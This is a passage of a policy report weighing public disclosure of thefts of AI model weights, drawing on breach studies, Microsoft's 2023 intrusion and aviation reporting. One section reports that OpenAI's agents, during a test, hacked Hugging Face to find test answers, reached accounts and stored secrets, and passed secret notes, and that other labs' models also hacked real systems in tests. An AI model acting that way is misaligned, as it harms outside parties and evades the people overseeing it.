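There is some evidence that labs use these channels. Google said it referred Linwei Ding's case to law enforcement after its own investigation, and OpenAI contacted the FBI within days of finding the recorder. The September 2026 advisory on distillation identified the models each Chinese company had queried, and the agencies probably got at least some of that information from the developers. But OpenAI did not call the FBI in 2023. The public usually hears about a confidential report only if it leads to an arrest or an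 official warning, and no public figures show how often labs report thefts to the FBI, CISA or the Forum, or how often they decide not to.

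## Should breaches be made public?

US law lets labs keep many thefts of weights or research secret, so labs often decide for themselves whether to disclose them. The decision is unusually hard in espionage cases because the lab often doesn't know what was taken. If it announces the theft before finding out, it may get the facts wrong, but the thief may use the material while the lab investigates.

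### The case for disclosure

A public warning lets other labs look for the same attacker. A state that breaks into one frontier developer will probably try the others, often with the same malware or servers. If an intruder gets into five labs and each has an independent 30% chance of noticing, there is an 83% chance that at least one will notice. If that lab warned the rest, each lab's chance of finding out could rise from 30% to as much as 83%.

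In the Operation Aurora hacking campaign, attackers from China broke into Google and more than two dozen other companies. Only Google confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board was a US panel of officials and private experts that investigated major incidents.

Private warnings through the Frontier Model Forum would miss suppliers, universities and start-ups, and nobody knows in advance who the other victims are.

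Policy on export controls, security and the pace of development also depends on what has leaked. If a rival state already has a leading model's weights, limits on its chip supply matter more, because computing power determines how many copies it can run. A country gives up less by slowing development if it has already lost its lead. Officials can learn about leaks from classified briefings, but lawmakers have to defend expensive rules in public, and outside researchers can't check claims based on secret cases.

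The cases that become public are a skewed sample. Labs have good reason to publicise distillation by Chinese competitors, which puts the blame on someone else, and to say little about a stolen password, which makes them look careless. Policy based on published cases will therefore probably focus too much on distillation. Publishing a yearly count of thefts by type would correct much of this bias without helping attackers.

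Another argument for disclosure is that people outside the lab bear much of the loss. Investors own shares in a company whose main asset may have been copied, customers may have given it confidential material, and governments may have to deal with attacks that use the stolen model. Critics reply that most people could do little with the news. A shopper can replace a stolen card, they argue, but a hospital that learns a state has copied a model can only take precautions it should be taking anyway. However, investors can sell their shares, customers can demand an audit, and governments can act on a confidential report. The argument therefore supports telling each group what it can use more than publishing everything.

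### Does embarrassment make companies spend more?

Supporters of disclosure also expect publicity to shame companies into better security. This works only if someone punishes the company, and the evidence that customers or investors do so is weak.

In September 2014 a journalist revealed that criminals had stolen card details from the US retailer Home Depot. The company later put the number at 56 million cards. In *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?*, Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024) used one large bank's debit card records to follow 302 Home Depot stores for 20 weeks. They reasoned that angry customers could easily switch only if there was a competing Lowe's nearby, so they compared the 188 stores that had a Lowe's within three miles with the 114 that did not. They found no sign of lost sales. Their sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of more than 10%, but their estimate for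 customer visits makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely.

Investors react a little more. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, studied 54 filings in which 36 US companies reported material incidents to the SEC. Share prices fell an average of 3.07% between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. They fell 7.49% for companies worth less than $2 billion and rose 0.43% for larger ones. These figures are rough because Block did not subtract general market movements and some companies filed two or three times, possibly about the same incident.

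Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, did adjust for market movements. Across incidents from 2012 to 2022, they found an average loss of 0.89% in share value, which was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for similar companies' shares moving together and for extra volatility around such news. The average loss was larger for data breaches, at 1.3%, but a leading AI company's shares can easily move that much on an ordinary day.

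*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024) cites research by Amir, Levi and Livne as finding that managers under-report attacks and that the victim's market value falls by 3.6% over the following month. In that research, the 3.6% applied to attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders later revealed. When companies disclosed attacks themselves, the loss was about 0.7%. The withheld attacks were probably more serious, so the cover-up probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

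US securities filings give a mixed picture of how companies behave when they must disclose breaches. The law firm Debevoise (2025) counted 26 companies that had reported an incident as material in nearly 14 months under the SEC's disclosure rule. Many early filers added that the incident had not had a material impact, and an earlier Debevoise note (2024) found that companies were disclosing incidents faster than they could work out the financial effects. In May 2024 the SEC asked companies to report minor incidents under a separate, voluntary heading. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, counted 41 companies that had disclosed incidents since April 2024, 26 of them under the voluntary heading.

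Companies therefore often disclose breaches when they don't have to, probably in part because criminals tend to cause outages or post stolen data online, so the news would come out anyway. Spies try to avoid both, so the companies' record is weak evidence of whether a lab would voluntarily disclose a theft that would otherwise stay secret.

### What notification laws have achieved

Since the early 2000s every US state has passed a law that requires companies to tell people when someone steals their personal data. Because states acted at different times, researchers can compare those with a law to those without one. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) made this comparison in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, using federal data for 2002 to 2009, and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most 35% of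 the identity thefts whose origin was known, so the effect on identity theft as a whole was probably no more than about 2%.

A later study by Aniket Kesari of New York University estimated the effects of different parts of these laws separately. It compared each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states, used to estimate what would have happened without it. According to Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work*, the basic duty to tell consumers had only a small effect, but requiring companies to notify a state regulator cut reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that did not exempt low-risk breaches increased these reports by 4%, perhaps because people who receive many trivial warnings start to ignore the serious ones.

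The results for consumers have little bearing on espionage. Victims of identity theft usually notice it and complain, so researchers can count the cases, and a warning lets people protect themselves, for example by cancelling a credit card. Nobody can count undetected thefts of model weights, and a warning wouldn't let outsiders disable a stolen model. The result for regulators is more relevant because it probably comes from changes in what companies do. But it isn't clear evidence for confidential reporting, since some state regulators publish the notices they receive.

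### The case against disclosure

An announcement can show a spy what investigators noticed and, by omission, what they missed. If a lab says it has removed malware from one server, an intruder with access to two others knows to rely on those. The announcement could also confirm that a stolen file was genuine and not a decoy. But attackers often learn they have been detected before any announcement, when defenders shut them out. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read officials' email. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June, and the hackers almost immediately tried to trick their way back into the same mailboxes. Microsoft published its first post about the attack 17 days later. Once a lab has closed the attacker's route, publication adds little risk if the lab doesn't explain how it detected the intrusion. The objection to publishing is much stronger while the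 lab still suspects that the attacker has another way in.

Publicity can also spoil an investigation, because a suspect who reads the news may destroy evidence or leave the country. This justifies delaying disclosure, but not withholding it permanently. Counterintelligence investigations can last for years, and the investigators will nearly always want more time, so someone else should decide when the delay ends.

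Early attribution is often wrong. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea made their malware resemble the work of a North Korean group, but US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. A lab that blamed the wrong country could cause a diplomatic dispute and send other defenders looking for the wrong malware. It can avoid this by publishing the facts without naming a culprit. Many readers would still assume China was responsible, so the lab should say that it doesn't know who was.

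Disclosure can penalise the companies that search hardest for breaches. Suppose two labs each suffer four intrusions in a year. One searches carefully and finds three, and the other finds one. If both publish what they find, the careful lab appears to have had three times as many intrusions. Its managers might then see monitoring as a source of bad publicity and spend less on it.

This is probably the hardest objection to answer. Regulators could treat a breach more leniently if the company found it than if an outsider did. They could also publish how well each lab detects staged break-ins, so that readers can interpret the number of breaches it reports. Companies' own descriptions of their security would not be enough. Haapamäki and Sihvonen analysed 3,440 such descriptions from US annual reports filed in 2024 and found that differences in quality depended mainly on factors such as company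 size and financial performance.

News of spying can also increase suspicion of foreign staff. After the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room, Attorney General Todd Blanche described an "alleged attempt by a Saudi national to steal sensitive communications" (Tucker, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*). The criminal complaint did not explain what Alfozan meant to do with any recordings. The China Initiative, a US campaign against economic espionage that ended in 2022, provides some evidence of the harm such suspicion can do. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 US academics of Chinese descent and found widespread fear that led many to consider leaving the country or giving up federal grants. Their survey measured the effect of investigations and prosecutions, not of companies announcing breaches.

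Reports of theft may also encourage talk of an AI race. Politicians could cite a stolen model as a reason to drop safety limits and move faster, though the theft would be at least as good a reason to improve security first. Secrecy does not reliably prevent either problem, because arrests become public and rumours spread. Companies and officials can do more by describing the insider's access and the controls that failed, and by mentioning nationality only where it matters to the case.

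### Microsoft's wrong explanation

The Cyber Safety Review Board's investigation of the 2023 Microsoft intrusion is relevant because it concerned suspected state espionage against a large technology company. The hackers got into mailboxes belonging to 22 organisations and 503 related individuals, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board gathered information from 20 organisations, and Microsoft cooperated fully.

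In September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the results of its investigation. It said the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a system's memory saved when the system fails. Microsoft soon realised it had found no crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct its public post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had asked about it repeatedly.

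Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft knew the cause would also assume that it had fixed the problem. But after nine months Microsoft was still investigating and did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. It had considered 46 hypotheses, including that an insider or a quantum computer was involved.

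Publication helped outsiders find out more. The security company Wiz examined Microsoft's account and concluded that the stolen key could have given access to many more kinds of application than Microsoft had first reported. Google connected at least one entity tied to the hackers with the group behind Operation Aurora. A month after the Board's report, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to put security ahead of new features, and the company linked part of senior executives' pay to security. This is some evidence that embarrassment can change a company even if its share price barely moves. But Microsoft had also disclosed a separate Russian intrusion that January, so the report may not have been the main cause.

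Confidential reporting also went wrong in this case. Microsoft was reluctant to share data with CISA until it was more certain of what had happened. Microsoft's early advice led British investigators to spend their first two days collecting victims' devices to test a theory that proved wrong.

Most of these lessons apply to AI labs, but a lab might never discover the theft. The State Department found the Microsoft intrusion because it had paid extra for detailed logs of access to its own mailboxes. Copying a model's weights would not disturb any customer's account, so customers would be unlikely to raise the alarm. There may also be no Board to insist on a correction, since the US government dismissed all its members in January 2025.

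### Confidential reporting in aviation

Supporters of confidential reporting often point to aviation. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

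In 1976 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began funding a reporting system run by NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA removes anything that identifies them before it adds reports to a public database or sends out warnings. The FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

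NASA has received more than two million reports. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved, so the accident rate doesn't show how much the reports contributed. The reports also can't show how common a problem is, because they are voluntary.

AI labs could copy two features of the aviation reporting system: an independent body that receives the reports, and lenient treatment for those who report promptly. Anonymity would be harder to copy, because only a handful of companies could have sent a given report about a stolen frontier model, while thousands of crews could have sent one about a difficult runway. Pilots also usually know when they have had a near miss, whereas a lab may never notice a theft. Finally, a foreign intelligence service would read the reports to find out what labs have learned, a risk that doesn't arise when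 pilots report natural hazards such as mountains.

### The hidden recorder and the Hugging Face break-in

Disclosure worked differently for the recorder hidden at OpenAI and for the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents carried out during a test. The agents were looking for answers to the test, not spying for a government or a competitor.

| | Hidden recorder | Hugging Face break-in |
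|---|---|---|
| Start and discovery | Planted about 28 September, found on 30 September | Agents got in on 9 July; Hugging Face detected them within about a week |
| Reported to the authorities | OpenAI contacted the FBI before the arrest on 9 October | Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July |
| Public disclosure | 13 October, through court papers and OpenAI's confirmation | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
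| What came out later | Alleged file uploads and dozens of other recordings | Misuse of four accounts on other services; access to 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets |

Keeping the discovery of the recorder secret helped the investigation. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI added a camera to the room. The camera allegedly filmed Alfozan checking behind the television, which a public announcement on 30 September would probably have prevented. According to Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026), Alfozan, his wife and a third family member had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, so publicity might have led them to leave earlier. The court papers did not name the company, but OpenAI confirmed that it was the victim.

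During the 13-day delay, other labs had no public warning to search their own meeting rooms. The FBI could have warned their security chiefs privately, but neither the FBI nor the labs have said whether it did. OpenAI's early assurance that it had no sign of stolen weights, code or customer data could also mislead, because it described only what the company had found so far. Prosecutors later alleged that Alfozan had uploaded files.

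Hugging Face disclosed its breach before it knew who had attacked it or everything it had lost. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company told users to replace their access tokens and said that an AI agent had carried out the attack, but that it did not know which model the agent ran on. Users could protect themselves without knowing the culprit, which answers much of the worry about attribution.

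The announcement also seems to have helped OpenAI identify its own agents as the attacker. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that OpenAI apparently did not know its agents had hacked another company until Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI (2026) says its own security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. These accounts can both be true if the team had noticed the activity on its own network but did not know it had reached another company. OpenAI took responsibility five days after Hugging Face's post. A foreign intelligence service would not have come forward, so publication would rarely identify a spy this quickly.

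Other defenders learned from the case within weeks. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on 27 July, after hundreds of corporate security chiefs had reviewed it. The security company Elastic matched each stage of the attack to detection rules that its customers could switch on. Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The two companies may have checked for such incidents because of the Hugging Face case, although the timing doesn't prove it.

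OpenAI published its account in stages, with updates on 28 and 29 July, more detail at a security conference on 5 August and a technical report on 26 August. Two independent research firms published their own reports that day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The incomplete account in July was more useful to other defenders than a full one in late August would have been. But OpenAI could reconstruct much of what happened from records of its own agents, while a victim of espionage has no records from the spy's side.

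### Four designs for disclosure

The choice isn't only between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

| Design | How it would work | Objections it meets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | The lab issues a short public notice within days and adds details later | Wrong attribution, if the notice names no culprit | It may alert an attacker or suspect |
| Delayed publication | The lab publishes once it has shut out the attacker or police have made an arrest; an outside official approves any extension | Alerting the attacker, spoiling an investigation, most wrong attribution | Other victims wait, and careful labs still look worse |
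| Confidential reporting with public statistics | Labs report every serious breach to an independent body, which publishes yearly totals | All except race talk, to a large extent, if the totals don't identify labs or suspects | It puts little public pressure on any one lab |
| Sharing among labs | Security teams exchange technical signs of an attack within hours or days | Alerting the attacker, penalising careful labs and suspicion of foreign staff, if members keep names and details secret | The public and smaller developers learn nothing |

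Immediate publication is best when outsiders can use the information to protect themselves, as Hugging Face's users could. Delayed publication is better when a lab has just found a spy who doesn't know they've been discovered, but it needs a deadline that the lab can't extend by itself. Otherwise a lab could keep an embarrassing breach secret for years by claiming that it is still investigating.

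Statistics would be the most useful form of disclosure for policy, but there are so few labs that the figures could reveal which one was breached. If five developers reported to the same body and it announced one theft of weights, journalists would soon ask each of them about it. The body could publish ranges, combine several years or include suppliers and cloud hosts in the totals, though each would make the numbers less informative. Readers would also need to know how hard the labs had looked for thefts, because a rise from two reported thefts to six could mean that attacks had tripled or that labs had installed better monitoring.

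Warning each other is the fastest way for labs to stop an attacker who is moving from one lab to the next. The warnings need to include only technical signs such as malware samples and server addresses, so a lab wouldn't have to reveal what it lost. Competing labs may still hold back anything that reveals a weakness, and a spy on one lab's security team could read the warnings from all the others. Labs could limit both problems by sending warnings through a small, vetted group that removes the victim's name.

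The designs work best together. A lab that discovered a theft could warn the government and other labs within three days, then tell the public within 120 days unless an outside official approved a longer delay. The theft would also count in that year's statistics. This arrangement would still penalise careful labs somewhat, so breaches that labs find themselves would need lenient treatment.

In any public notice, the lab should also distinguish what it knows the attacker took from what the attacker could have reached, identify what it can't determine because logs are missing, and give a date for the next update. When Microsoft disclosed the Russian intrusion in January 2024, it reported that the hackers had read senior staff's email. Nearly two months later, it added that they had also got into source code and internal systems. If Microsoft had given a date for an update, customers would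 have known that the first account was provisional.
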